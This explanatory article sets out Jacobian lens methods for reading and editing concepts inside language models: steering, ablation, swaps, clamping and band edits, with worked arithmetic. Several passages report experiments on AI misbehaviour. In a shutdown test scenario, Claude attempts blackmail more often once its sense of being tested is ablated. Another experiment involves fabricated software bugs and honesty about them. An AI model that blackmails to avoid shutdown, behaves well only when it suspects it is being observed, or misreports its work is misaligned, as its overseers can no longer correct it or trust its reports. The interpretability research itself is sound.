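Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers really lack workspace content. The model may need several layers to form concepts that it could put into words. Or it may form them earlier in a way that the lens can't read, perhaps because the lens's linear approximation has the most layers to cover there. The small effective dimension in the early layers fits both explanations. The country test makes a real change near L38 more likely, but it can't rule out readable concepts of other kinds at earlier layers.

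The late boundary is less certain. Gurnee and colleagues chose it after examining the measurements, and they call the decision "somewhat post-hoc". They have no general rule for distinguishing a concept the model is still using from a word it is about to output. The predicted next token sometimes appears in the middle of the band, so its presence alone doesn't mark the end of the band.

Measuring only 25 layers makes the transitions look sharper than they are. Gurnee and colleagues also note that the change is more gradual in some models, and that the blocks of similar layers can contain smaller blocks. They mainly studied large, fully trained models and don't know how the workspace depends on model size or when it emerges during training.

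Nanda and his collaborators repeated the CKA analysis on Qwen 3.6 27B and found a less tidy pattern. The workspace seemed to consist of two or three overlapping bands, for a total of four or five in the whole model. Nanda is convinced that language models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, but he thinks some of the evidence about its detailed structure may have other explanations or may not apply to other models.

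Evidence from smaller models is thin. In the *J-Space* test of Gemma 3 4B, "spiders" appeared roughly 62% to 71% of the way through the model. This is within the range found in Sonnet 4.5, but a single prompt can't show where the band begins or ends. In *JLence*, "France" ranked first at layer 6 of Qwen2.5 1.5B, well before the 38% mark. The Sonnet 4.5 percentages are therefore only a starting point for other models, and researchers need to measure the band again in each one.

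## How is a concept changed once it has been read?

Once a researcher has used a lens to read "spider" at some layer, they can use the same lens vector to change the activation there. Gurnee and colleagues do this by steering, ablating or swapping. Many of their experiments repeat the edit over a range of layers, which causes further problems, so the edits are easiest to understand at a single layer.

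Suppose the residual stream has three numbers. The lens vectors are v_s = (1, 0, 0) for "spider" and v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "ant", and the activation is h = (3, 1, 2). The third number stands for everything else in the activation, such as that the question is about legs. Both lens vectors have length one, and their inner products with h give raw scores of 3 for "spider" and 2.6 for "ant".

### Steering and ablation

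Steering adds a multiple a of a concept's vector v:

h′ = h + a v

Adding one unit of "ant" gives (3.6, 1.8, 2). The ant score rises by 1, to 3.6, but it only matches the spider score, which also rises by 0.6 because the two vectors overlap. A negative coefficient a moves the activation away from the concept.

Ablation subtracts the activation's entire projection onto the vector:

h′ = h − (⟨v, h⟩ / ⟨v, v⟩) v

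The division makes the result independent of the length of v. Ablating "spider" gives (0, 1, 2), which reduces the spider score to zero but lowers the ant score from 2.6 to 0.8. A score of zero may also be unusual for the model, so Belrose and colleagues used the average instead.

Removing overlapping concepts one at a time may not remove them all completely. Ablating "ant" after "spider" gives (−0.48, 0.36, 2), and the spider score is no longer zero. To remove both completely, the researcher has to calculate their contributions together, and a swap requires the same calculation.

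### The swap

A swap exchanges the activation's lens coordinates for two concepts. The researcher puts the two lens vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix, V = [v_s v_t], and computes

c = pinv(V) h

h′ = h + a V(swap(c) − c)

Here pinv(V) is the pseudoinverse of V, which finds the combination of the two vectors that comes closest to h. The two numbers in c are the amounts of each vector in that combination, swap(c) reverses their order, and a is the strength, normally 1.

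In the example, only the ant vector has a second entry, so the activation's second number must come from "ant". That takes 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 units. These units also contribute 0.75 to the first number, which leaves 2.25 for "spider". The coordinates are therefore c = (2.25, 1.25). Reversing them means removing one unit of "spider" and adding one unit of "ant":

h′ = (3, 1, 2) − (1, 0, 0) + (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.6, 1.8, 2)

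The spider score is now 2.6 and the ant score is 3, so the two have swapped. The third number is still 2.

Exchanging the raw scores without using the pseudoinverse would make the edit too small. The scores differ by only 0.4, so the edit would remove 0.4 units of "spider" and add 0.4 units of "ant", giving (2.84, 1.32, 2). "Spider" would still score higher, at 2.84 against 2.76 for "ant". Raw scores understate the difference because each one includes part of the other concept. For two vectors of length one with inner product ρ, exchanging raw scores makes only 1 − ρ of the intended change. That is 40% here and would be 10% if the inner product were 0.9.

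| Edit | Activation | Spider score | Ant score | Lens coordinates (spider, ant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 2) | 3 | 2.6 | (2.25, 1.25) |
| Steering with one unit of "ant" | (3.6, 1.8, 2) | 3.6 | 3.6 | (2.25, 2.25) |
| Ablation of "spider" | (0, 1, 2) | 0 | 0.8 | (−0.75, 1.25) |
| Exchange of raw scores | (2.84, 1.32, 2) | 2.84 | 2.76 | (1.85, 1.65) |
| Swap | (2.6, 1.8, 2) | 2.6 | 3 | (1.25, 2.25) |
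| Swap at double strength | (2.2, 2.6, 2) | 2.2 | 3.4 | (0.25, 3.25) |

The table also shows that ablation and the swap measure "spider" differently. The activation contains only 2.25 units of "spider", but ablation subtracts three, because the projection also counts the part of "ant" that points in the "spider" direction. This leaves "spider" with a negative coordinate. The coordinate of "ant" doesn't change, even though its score drops.

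When the two vectors have the same length, a swap at normal strength is a reflection, so it doesn't change the activation's length. If the vectors' lengths differ, the swap still exchanges the coordinates but may not exchange the scores.

The size of a swap depends on what the activation already contains. If neither concept is present, the swap does nothing. At a position where "ant" is already stronger than "spider", the swap strengthens "spider".

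Gurnee and colleagues describe one of their swaps more loosely. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and it chose soccer. They say they then subtracted the projection onto "Soccer" and added an equal amount of "Rugby", after which the model answered "Rugby". Taken literally, that description would turn the example activation into (1.8, 3.4, 2), a much larger change than the pseudoinverse makes. The pseudoinverse formula is therefore the one to use for reproducing the results. *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a public tool for trying these edits, also uses it.

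Adding columns to V lets the method swap several pairs of concepts at once. When Sonnet 4.5 had to give the antonym of "small" in Chinese, the lens showed both "big" and "bigger" in English. The researchers swapped these for "long" and "longer", and the answer changed from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long". In another test, the model had counted 46 characters in a line of text. When the researchers swapped each number in the forties for the matching number in the sixties, the model's answer changed to 65, close to the 66 that an exact swap would give.

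### Reading, editing and reading again

For the spider prompt, the full procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model without an edit, and use the lens to find the layers and positions where "spider" ranks high.
2. Choose a replacement of the same kind that implies a different answer.
3. Edit the activations at the chosen layer and positions, then let the remaining layers run.
4. Apply the lens again at later layers.
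5. Compare the output with the clean pass and with a control edit of the same size.

The replacement should be another animal so that the later layers can look up its number of legs. Replacing the original with "ant" should change the answer to 6. With "scorpion", the answer would stay at 8 even if the edit worked perfectly, and with "Tuesday", there would be no particular answer to expect. In the sports experiment, Gurnee and colleagues chose replacements that weren't already among the model's ten most likely answers, so that slightly boosting a close runner-up wouldn't count as a success.

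The replacement must also be a single token, spelled exactly as it is in the vocabulary. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space. *Jacobian Lens Playground* tells users to copy the word from the lens readout so they keep the space.

The second reading helps explain a failed edit. If "spider" has returned a few layers later, the model has probably recomputed it from the rest of the prompt. If "ant" is still there but the answer is 8, the layers that produce the answer may not use this direction, or they may have read "spider" before the edit. When the edit succeeds, 6 should appear in the readings after "ant" does.

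Gurnee and colleagues checked the lens on conversations in which researchers had steered Claude Opus 4.6 towards or away from the idea that it was being tested. The steering vector didn't depend on the lens, because it came from pairs of prompts that presented the same content as a test or as an ordinary conversation. The lens scores for "fictional" and "simulation" rose and fell with the steering on all six sets of tasks.

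A control edit tests whether the answer changes just because the activation was disturbed. The swap in the example moves the activation by about 0.89, so a control would move it the same distance in an unrelated direction. A random direction is a fairly weak control, because MLPs in the workspace layers amplify lens vectors far more than random ones, and almost any lens vector might therefore have a larger effect. A lens vector for another animal is a stricter control.

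### What each edit can show

Ablation tests whether the model needs a concept. If removing "spider" makes the answer 8 much less likely, and removing another animal doesn't, the model was probably using "spider". Steering and swaps test whether the concept is enough to change the result. A swap is the more demanding test, because many kinds of damage could stop the model from answering 8, but few would make it answer 6.

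A model can rely on a concept for one task but not for a similar one. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked it to name either the country or a different one. Ablating "France" in the early workspace layers barely affected the first task, but in the second it made the model about five times as likely to answer "France" by mistake. Ablating another country's vector by the same amount caused only a slight increase. The model apparently used the early "France" to avoid outputting the word. Ablating "France" in the late workspace layers made the model less likely to answer "France" in both tasks.

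One concept may also have many lens vectors, which can be ablated together. In a test scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to prevent its own shutdown, the researchers ablated the lens vectors for 28 tokens associated with tests and fiction, including "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark". The share of responses in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before the ablation, so its belief that the scenario was a test had been one reason for its good behaviour.

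Another useful control is to apply the same ablation to a model that shouldn't depend on the concept. Researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when asked. This also made it more honest about software bugs it had fabricated, even when nobody asked for a reflection. On a scale where 1 is the most dishonest, its score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating 176 tokens related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. The same ablation left the original model at 0.25, so it doesn't make every model less honest.

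Swapping one concept for another can show what later layers do with it. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Sonnet 4.5 passes through 21 and 42 before reaching 49. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63, the top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Both answers follow from applying the remaining steps to 63, which would not be expected if the edit merely pushed the model towards certain outputs. The lens also showed the word "doubled", and replacing it with "tripled" gave 70 again, this time from 21 × 3 + 7.

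Replacing 17 or 4 had almost no effect, although the model can't calculate 21 without them. It may have used them before the edited layers, or it may represent them along other directions. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition takes place outside the directions the lens identifies.

The researchers also checked whether swapping an intermediate concept, such as "spider", works only because its vector contains a little of the answer. If so, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer should take effect at the same depth. They tried both swaps at different depths, and the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier.

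Edits to planned rhymes provide similar evidence. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "coming fight". Replacing the planned "fight" with "light" produced "morning light". The edit also changed the word before the rhyme, which wouldn't happen if it only made the model more likely to say "light".

### Choosing the layer and the positions

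An edit can come too early or too late in the network. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on the same calculation in Claude Opus 4.5. To replace 21 with another number, they averaged activations over many prompts where the first sum was that number, and subtracted the average over prompts where it was 21. They added the difference to the residual stream at a single layer, then repeated the test for each layer they measured. If the new number is 30, for example, the answer should become 67. They counted an edit as successful when the implied answer had a higher logit than 49, the original answer.

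Replacing 21 changed the answer only around L71. Replacing 42 worked around L79, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers. The Jacobian lens first showed each number clearly at these same depths, although the edits didn't use lens vectors. A one-layer edit can be limited to a narrow range of layers. Here, the model hasn't yet calculated 21 before L71, and it has already turned it into 42 by L79.

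The researcher must also decide which positions to edit. Attention may already have copied "spider" from "webs" to later positions, so an edit at "webs" alone can miss copies that the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues usually edit every position, which covers those copies but also includes the last position, where the model predicts the next word. Steering towards "ant" there, especially in a late layer, may just make the model output "ant".

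Researchers sometimes leave out positions or tokens that are too close to the output. When they ablated the ten strongest lens vectors at each position, they left alone the vectors for any token among the model's ten most likely outputs without the edit. In a test on poetry, they did not edit the position of the rhyme word.

Editing just part of the input can show whether the model reports a concept only when the task calls for it. In one run of the injected-thought test, the researchers added the vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message. The model didn't say "lightning" at the start of its reply, but did when it reached the point of naming the thought.

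### Choosing the strength

The size of an edit at a given steering strength depends on the length of the vector. *Jacobian Lens Playground* scales each vector to a standard length before adding it. When Gurnee and colleagues compared different kinds of vectors, they scaled the edits to the same size, or tried a range of strengths and used the best one for each kind.

The edit must be strong enough that the original concept no longer dominates, but not so strong that the rest of the activation becomes too small by comparison. Adding ten units of "ant" to the example gives (9, 9, 2). The third number hasn't changed, but each later attention and MLP block normalises its input. When the activation is scaled to length one, its third entry is 0.53 before the edit and 0.16 after it. Later blocks may then receive plenty of "ant" and too little information about the question.

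A swap at normal strength avoids this if the vectors have equal lengths, because it doesn't change the activation's length. But the swap can be too weak if the lens vector captures only part of the model's concept. Gurnee and colleagues therefore sometimes double the strength, which redirects more answers. In the example, this reduces the spider coordinate to 0.25. Tripling the strength would make the coordinate negative, at −0.75, which the model may never produce by itself.

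### Earlier and alternative methods

Researchers were adding and removing directions before the Jacobian lens was introduced. Activation steering often begins with two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a cheerful tone and a gloomy one. The researcher subtracts the average activation of one set from that of the other and adds the difference to the model's activations during a new run. The method also works for concepts that have no single-word name. However, *J-Space* notes that the resulting direction may include other differences between the two sets. If the cheerful prompts are also shorter, adding the direction may affect length as well as tone.

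Directional ablation also has forerunners, such as the experiments on BERT by Elazar and colleagues in 2020 and, more recently, the refusal direction that Barez and colleagues discuss. In both cases, researchers need examples of a property to find its direction, while a lens provides a direction for every word in the vocabulary.

The closest forerunner of the spider experiment came from Li and colleagues in 2024. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Li's team used the logit lens to identify the unstated intermediate step of a multi-hop question in the middle layers, then changed the answer by editing the activation along the decoded directions. Using the same word directions for both reading and editing therefore predates the Jacobian lens. On multi-hop questions, Gurnee and colleagues found that ablating Jacobian lens vectors changed the output about twice as much as ablating logit lens or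 tuned lens vectors, measured by KL divergence.

Other recent methods take their directions from dictionaries of learned features. *J-Space* notes that Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) had already traced two-hop reasoning and planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features can represent concepts that have no single-word name, but researchers have to train the dictionary and then work out what each feature means, which the Jacobian lens can help with. One feature responded most strongly to passages of technical prose, which suggested an ordinary label, but the lens translated its direction as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". In the blackmail scenario, 28 out of 50 responses called the scenario a test. Suppressing this feature reduced that number to 10, which supports the lens's label.

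A commenter on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* recommends another approach from 2025, the detached Jacobian, which treats the whole network as one linear map that exactly reproduces the output for a particular input. The commenter argues that this exactness also makes it effective for steering. But the map is exact only for the original input, and steering changes the activations, so exactness alone doesn't guarantee that the edit will work as intended.

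Gurnee and colleagues also developed a template lens for words that consist of several tokens. They had Claude write short passages that lead up to a word without including it, then averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages. The vector for a word w is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average for that word and μ is the average over all words. The matrix Σ describes how the activations normally vary, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Multiplying by the inverse gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway.

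The swap formula works unchanged on these vectors. In a prompt asking for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, replacing "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". The same swap failed with the Jacobian lens because it has vectors only for fragments such as "tch" and "beeth". However, the template lens needs a few hundred model runs for each word, and like the tuned lens it sometimes shows the final answer too early.

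## What goes wrong when an edit is applied at several layers at once?

Editing the residual stream at a single layer often isn't enough. In the spider prompt, "spider" may rank high in the lens readout across many layers, and any of those layers may write it to the stream again or copy it to another position. An edit at L50 doesn't affect an attention head that already read "spider" at L46, and it doesn't prevent an MLP at L58 from adding the concept back. Researchers therefore often repeat an edit at every layer in a band.

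Gurnee and colleagues edit several layers at once in many of their experiments. They replaced "France" with "China" at every token position across a band of intermediate layers to see whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would name a different capital, language and continent. For the swaps in the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, they edited the upper half of the network. To remove 28 words related to tests and fiction, they edited the whole workspace band.

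The formulas for steering, ablation and swaps each describe an edit to one activation. They don't cover what should happen at the next edited layer, where the activation already contains the previous edit. The results below are derived from those formulas, not measured on a model. The calculations first assume that the layers between edits add nothing, so the stream carries each edit forward unchanged, and that each word's lens vector is the same at every layer. Neither assumption is true of a real model, and dropping them changes some of the results.

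### Swaps that undo themselves

Suppose an activation has lens coordinates of 4 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", or (4, 1). Swapping them gives (1, 4). Applying the same formula at the next layer swaps the already edited coordinates, which restores (4, 1). A third swap gives (1, 4) again, so the edit takes effect only when it is applied at an odd number of layers.

Changing the strength doesn't solve this. A swap at strength a leaves the sum of the two coordinates unchanged and multiplies their difference by 1 − 2a. The table shows the result for (4, 1) at several strengths.

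| Strength a | Factor 1 − 2a | After one layer | After two layers | After three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | (3.25, 1.75) | (2.88, 2.13) | (2.69, 2.31) |
| 0.5 | 0 | (2.5, 2.5) | (2.5, 2.5) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| 1 | −1 | (1, 4) | (4, 1) | (1, 4) |
| 2 | −3 | (−2, 7) | (16, −11) | (−38, 43) |

At double strength, each layer multiplies the difference between the coordinates by −3, so it goes from 3 to −9, then 27, then −81. After five layers, the "spider" coordinate is −362. A researcher who doubles the strength because a single-layer swap was too weak would get a very different edit when applying it across a band of layers.

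At any strength a between 0 and 1, the two coordinates move towards each other, so the band blends the concepts instead of exchanging them. For an even number of layers, no strength produces a full exchange, because that would require an even power of 1 − 2a to equal −1.

The result therefore depends on whether the number of edited layers is even or odd. If a researcher repeated the plain swap at exactly the 14 layers that Gurnee and colleagues measured in the workspace band, the last swap would undo the one before it, and the activation would leave the band with its original coordinates.

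In a real model, the layers between edits also write to the stream. A second swap helps if those layers have restored the original order, but otherwise it reverses the first swap's effect. Suppose they add five units of "spider" after the first swap, which turns (1, 4) into (6, 4). The second swap then gives (4, 6), which puts "ant" ahead again, as intended. But if they add only one unit, the second swap turns (2, 4) into (4, 2), which puts "spider" back ahead.

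Whether the edit works depends on how strongly each layer rewrites the concept, which can vary from prompt to prompt. If it fails, researchers could easily mistake the failure for evidence that the model doesn't use the concept "spider" at all.

### Edits that pile up

Steering has a simpler problem, which is that the edits add up. Adding two units of "ant" at each of five layers adds ten units in total. This can do as much damage as the single ten-unit edit in the previous section, which left too little of everything else in the activation after normalisation.

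One remedy is to divide the strength by the number of layers, adding 0.4 units at each of the five. The total is then 0.4 after the first edit, followed by 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and finally 2. If the model needs 1.5 units of "ant" before it will look up an ant's legs, the edit has no effect until the fourth layer. If the model looked up the legs before then, the edit fails even though the total later reaches 2.

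Once the layers between edits respond to them, the edit strength alone no longer determines the total change. MLPs in the workspace band respond far more strongly to lens vectors than to random directions, so adding a little of the "ant" vector may lead the next layer to write more of it, or to write something that counteracts it. Attention also copies edits to later positions, so if the researcher edits every position, the last one receives its own edit plus copies of earlier ones. The researcher can check the total only by reading the coordinates again at the end of the band.

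The lens vectors also contain errors. In the *External commentary*, Nanda argues that these errors matter more for edits than for readings. An ablation removes only part of the concept because the vector only partly matches the direction the model uses. Steering in the negative direction can make up for this, but it also pushes the activation along the vector's error.

Errors from edits at different layers can add up or partly cancel. Across five equal edits, the part of the vector that matches the concept adds up fivefold. The errors also grow fivefold if they all point the same way, but only about 2.2 times (the square root of five) if they point in unrelated directions. In the latter case, editing a band of layers would introduce less error than a single edit of the same total strength. Errors that point the same way seem more likely, at least between neighbouring layers, because the lens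 matrices for all layers come from the same texts and backward passes.

### Removal that leaves a remainder

Under the simplifying assumptions, ablation is safe to repeat. The first edit sets the activation's component along the "spider" vector to zero, so the next one has nothing to remove. Problems arise when a word's lens vector changes with depth.

A word's Jacobian lens vector changes direction between layers. The logit lens uses the same vector for a word at every layer, and the average angle between that vector and the Jacobian lens vector falls from about 90 degrees at L38 to about 46 degrees at L58. If a word's angles match these averages, its Jacobian lens vectors at L38 and L58 must be at least about 44 degrees apart.

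For example, suppose the activation is h = (2, 1), and the "spider" vector is (1, 0) at the first edited layer and (0.6, 0.8), 53 degrees away, at the second. The first ablation gives (0, 1), and the second gives (−0.48, 0.36). The activation now has no component along the second vector, but its component along the first, which the first ablation had set to zero, is −0.48.

This remainder is harmless if everything after the second edit reads "spider" along the new direction. But if a late component still reads along an early layer's direction, it would receive a negative amount of "spider", which might never occur in an unedited run.

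In the previous section, removing "spider" and then "ant" at a single layer left the same kind of remainder. Gurnee and colleagues use one ablation that removes ten lens vectors at each layer, which could leave many such remainders if the code removed the vectors one at a time.

Joint projection avoids this. The researcher puts all the vectors into one matrix V and subtracts everything that any combination of them can produce:

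h′ = h − V pinv(V) h

The result has no component along any of the vectors. In the example it is (0, 0), because the two "spider" vectors span the whole plane. The loss is proportionally smaller in a stream with thousands of dimensions, but it grows with the number of vectors. Removing the 14 "spider" vectors, one for each measured workspace layer, takes away up to 14 dimensions, and doing this for 28 words takes away up to 392. Anything else the model stores in those dimensions is lost too, including parts of related concepts such as "web". The method also removes the L58 vector's direction from the stream at L38, where that direction may mean something else.

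### Concepts that come back

After "spider" is ablated, the next layers can write it back using content that the edit left alone, such as "webs" in the prompt. If they write 1.5 units of "spider" between one ablation and the next, every component in between can read up to 1.5 units, even though measurements taken just after each ablation show zero.

Even with an edit after every layer, the model can still use the removed concept. Within a layer, the attention block writes to the stream before the MLP reads from it, so if attention rebuilds "spider", the MLP can use it before the edit at the end of the layer removes it. The concept can also return after the last edited layer.

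Earlier research found that language models often compensate for damage, an effect called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues removed the output of one attention layer and found that another layer made up for some of the loss. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads from models of several families and sizes. They found self-repair on ordinary text too, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, and the later components sometimes overcorrected.

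Rushing and Nanda traced part of the effect to the final normalisation, which can produce it without any component rebuilding what was removed. Removing something can make an activation shorter, and normalisation then scales up the rest. In the previous section's three-number example, ablating "spider" turns (3, 1, 2) into (0, 1, 2) and reduces its length from 3.74 to 2.24. After normalisation, the other two numbers are 1.67 times as large as they would have been without the ablation, so any separate evidence they contain for the answer 8 counts for more.

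Both studies show that later layers can compensate when components are removed. A lens edit removes directions instead, so the studies don't show how much later layers would compensate for ablating "spider".

Gurnee and colleagues found more direct evidence that concepts can re-enter the J-space. They derived vectors for many concepts by recording activations on prompts such as "Tell me about [concept]", then split each vector into a J-space component and a remainder. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another using only the remainders. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 5% of trials.

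The researchers suspected that later layers were reading the remainder and writing the concept back along its lens vectors. When they repeated the test while holding the relevant lens coordinates at their clean-pass values at every position and layer, the effect fell to zero. In a similar test, where they injected a concept and asked the model what it detected, the effect fell nearly to zero. On two-hop questions, the same control cut the effect of the remainders from 28% to 6%.

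These experiments used swaps and injections, so they don't measure how often a concept returns after an ablation. But they show that content outside the J-space can cause later layers to write a concept into the J-space, and ablating lens vectors leaves that content in place.

### Clamping

Holding coordinates at fixed values in this way is called clamping. It can keep a concept out, as in that control, or hold a swap in place across a band:

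1. Run the model without an edit, and record the lens coordinates of the chosen concepts at every layer and position to be edited.
2. Choose a target for each place. To keep a concept out, use the recorded coordinates. To swap two concepts, use the recorded coordinates in reverse order.
3. Run the model again. At each place, replace the current coordinates with the target.

In the notation of the previous section, the third step is

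h′ = h + V_ℓ(target_ℓ − pinv(V_ℓ) h)

where V_ℓ holds the lens vectors for layer ℓ. The formula first works out which coordinates the activation has now, then adds exactly what is needed to reach the target. It doesn't matter what earlier edits or the layers between them have done, so clamping doesn't toggle or pile up.

A similar method computes the change on the clean pass and adds that same change at each layer of the edited run. The next table shows how the methods' results differ when the clean coordinates are (4, 1) at every layer and the layers between edits add nothing.

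| Method | After one layer | After two layers | After three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap whatever coordinates are there | (1, 4) | (4, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Add the change worked out on the clean pass | (1, 4) | (−2, 7) | (−5, 10) |
| Clamp to the swapped clean coordinates | (1, 4) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |

All three are the same edit at a single layer, so a test on one layer can't tell them apart.

Using clean-pass values also makes the replacement concept's strength vary across layers as the original's does in the clean pass. If the clean (spider, ant) coordinates at three layers are (4, 1), (5, 1) and (2, 1), the clamped ones are (1, 4), (1, 5) and (1, 2). Clamping "ant" to one high value at every layer would keep it strong even in the last layers, where the model might output it as the next word.

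Controlling the coordinates this way also prevents them from responding to anything in the edited run. If a layer would normally clear "ant" after using it, the next edit restores it. Clamping therefore shows what the model does when the concept is forced to stay, which may differ from what it would do after a single edit.

Clamping the coordinate for "spider" also leaves the coordinates for "spiders" and the Chinese word for "spider" free to change. In their control on two-hop questions, Gurnee and colleagues therefore clamped the coordinates for all the tokens in the J-space component of the concept's vector, plus the token that names the concept.

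Another problem appears when the model writes more than one token. In the couplet experiment, the unedited model ended its line with "the coming fight" and the edited one with "the morning light". The runs differ from the word after "the" onward, so the clean coordinates recorded at that position belong to "coming", but the edited run has "morning" there. If the replacement text has more or fewer tokens, later positions no longer correspond.

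The researcher could clamp only the prompt, where the text is the same in both runs, but the concept could then return in the generated text. They could also run a new clean pass on the edited text after every token. This roughly doubles the computation, and it records how the unedited model processes text that it wouldn't have generated. Questions with one-token answers avoid the problem because every clean value comes from the prompt.

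### What the published swaps do

Gurnee and colleagues describe several of their swaps as "clamped", including the spider swap, the "France" swap and the one that changed a character count. But the formula in their methods section covers a single activation and takes its coordinates from that activation. They don't specify which values the edit should hold from one layer to the next. Repeating the formula at each layer would give the first row of the table. Clamping to swapped values from the clean pass would give the last row, but they describe clamping to clean-pass values only for their controls, where the values aren't swapped.

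The results fit the last row better, because doubling the strength made the team's swaps redirect more answers. At double strength, clamping would hold the coordinates at (−2, 7) across the band, which is a stronger version of the same edit, while a plain repeated swap would make them jump between large positive and negative values. This evidence is only indirect, because real layers rewrite the coordinates between edits. The team has released its prompts and the code for computing and applying the lens. Anyone replicating the swaps needs to state which rule they use, since two teams could follow the same published formula and get opposite results.

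### Finding the layer that mattered

A successful band edit shows that the concept matters somewhere in the band, but not at which layers. In Claude Opus 4.5, replacing the intermediate result 21 worked only around L71, and replacing 42 worked only around L79. One edit covering both depths could have changed the answer in either case, but it would not have shown that the model uses the two numbers at different stages.

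The usual remedy is a layer sweep, which applies the edit at one layer at a time and compares the outcomes. This takes 14 runs for the 14 measured workspace layers. But a sweep can miss a concept that the model keeps rewriting. If L50, L54 and L58 each rewrite "spider", an edit at any one of them may fail even though an edit at all three succeeds.

Testing combinations of layers would reveal this, but the 14 layers contain 105 bands of consecutive layers and 16,383 combinations in all. A method that needs fewer tests is to start with one layer and widen the band step by step, first from the early end and then from the late end, and note where the answer changes. This works only if the edit is safe to repeat. With plain swaps, each added layer could flip the result back, and the sweep would show a pattern caused by the formula rather than the model.

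Band edits also need more careful controls than single-layer ones, because the control should match the edit's total size as well as its size at each layer. Adding two units in the same direction at five layers moves the activation by ten units, while using a new random direction each time moves it by only about 4.5, because the random directions are nearly at right angles to each other. A control that picks new directions at each layer would therefore disturb the model less than the real edit does, making the edit look more specific than it is.

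### How wide a band can the model tolerate?

The broadest test of band edits is an ablation that targets no particular concept. At each position and layer in a band, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active lens vectors and removed the activation's projection onto them. They left out the vectors for the model's most likely next tokens, so that the edit would affect its reasoning more than its choice of output.

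The ablation chooses its targets again at each layer, so it can remove a concept that comes back, provided the concept is strong enough to rank in the top ten. This also means it can remove up to 50 different lens vectors at each position over five layers, and up to 140 over 14 layers, rather than just ten.

The researchers compared light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation, which differed only in the range of layers they covered. On two-hop questions, Sonnet 4.5 was almost always right without the ablation and almost always wrong with the heavy version. At most positions in ordinary text, the ablation changed the model's predictions much less. Where it did change them, the prediction usually depended on something the model had inferred from the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, and the ablated model gave a fluent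 but generic continuation instead.

They also tried the three versions on fourteen tasks:

- Five tasks were almost unaffected even by the heavy version: multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment, and judging whether sentences are grammatical.
- Seven fell well below the score of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, without any ablation: decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, two-hop reasoning, translating, and writing sonnets.
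- The other two used the same school-level maths problems. The model coped much better with the ablation when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the maths result by saying that written steps replace some of what the model would otherwise have to hold internally. This also fits how the edit works, because a number the model has written down re-enters the network at the first layer, below the ablated band.

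The five unaffected tasks are good evidence that the heavy ablation doesn't simply break the model. But comparing the three versions can't show which layers the other tasks depend on, because a wider band has more edits as well as different layers, and either could lower the score. The control with random directions covered only the medium range, so the heavy version has no direct comparison.

When the researchers asked models to describe their experiences, they removed the top ten vectors only between L38 and L54, because removing more vectors or moving to later layers tended to make the responses incoherent. Haiku 4.5's responses became incoherent before their content changed in any interesting way. *J-Space* concludes that the ablation is largely but not completely selective.

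Within that narrower band, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 still wrote fluently after the edit, but used far less language of sensation and feeling. As controls, the researchers weakened the activations along other sets of directions, such as the model's own activations on unrelated text, matching the size of the J-space ablation separately at each layer and position. These controls left the responses close to normal. Stories written under the J-space ablation were only slightly worse, which is also evidence against general damage.

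### Early and late layers can have opposite effects

Even when editing a band of layers leaves the text coherent, the edits may work against each other. In the clearest case, Sonnet 4.5 read a sentence about croissants and the Louvre and had to name either the country it implied or a different one. Ablating "France" in the early workspace layers (L38 to L54) barely affected naming but caused mistakes when the model had to avoid the word, while a late ablation (L75 to L92) made "France" less likely on both tasks. Gurnee and colleagues used 63 items for which the model gave the implied concept a probability of at least 85% when asked to name it and at most 15% when asked to avoid it.

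When the model has to avoid the concept, the two bands therefore push the result in opposite directions. An ablation across the whole workspace might raise the error rate, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on which effect was stronger. If the two effects cancelled, the researcher would see no change and might conclude that the model doesn't use the concept, even though it uses the concept in both bands.

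The early ablation's lack of effect on naming is also ambiguous. The model may not need "France" in those layers to name the country, or it may need the concept later and rebuild it from the croissants and the Louvre after the edited layers. Clamping the coordinate at a low value from L58 onwards would block the rebuilding, but it would also suppress the word itself, as the late ablation did.

That late effect makes the results of any ablation that covers the whole workspace band harder to interpret. In the blackmail scenario, removing words such as "fake" and "scenario" across the band almost stopped the model from calling the situation a test. Some of that change may have occurred only because the edit made the model less likely to write those words. Nanda raises this objection and suggests that deleting the words from the model's output vocabulary might also have substantially reduced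 how often the model called the situation a test.

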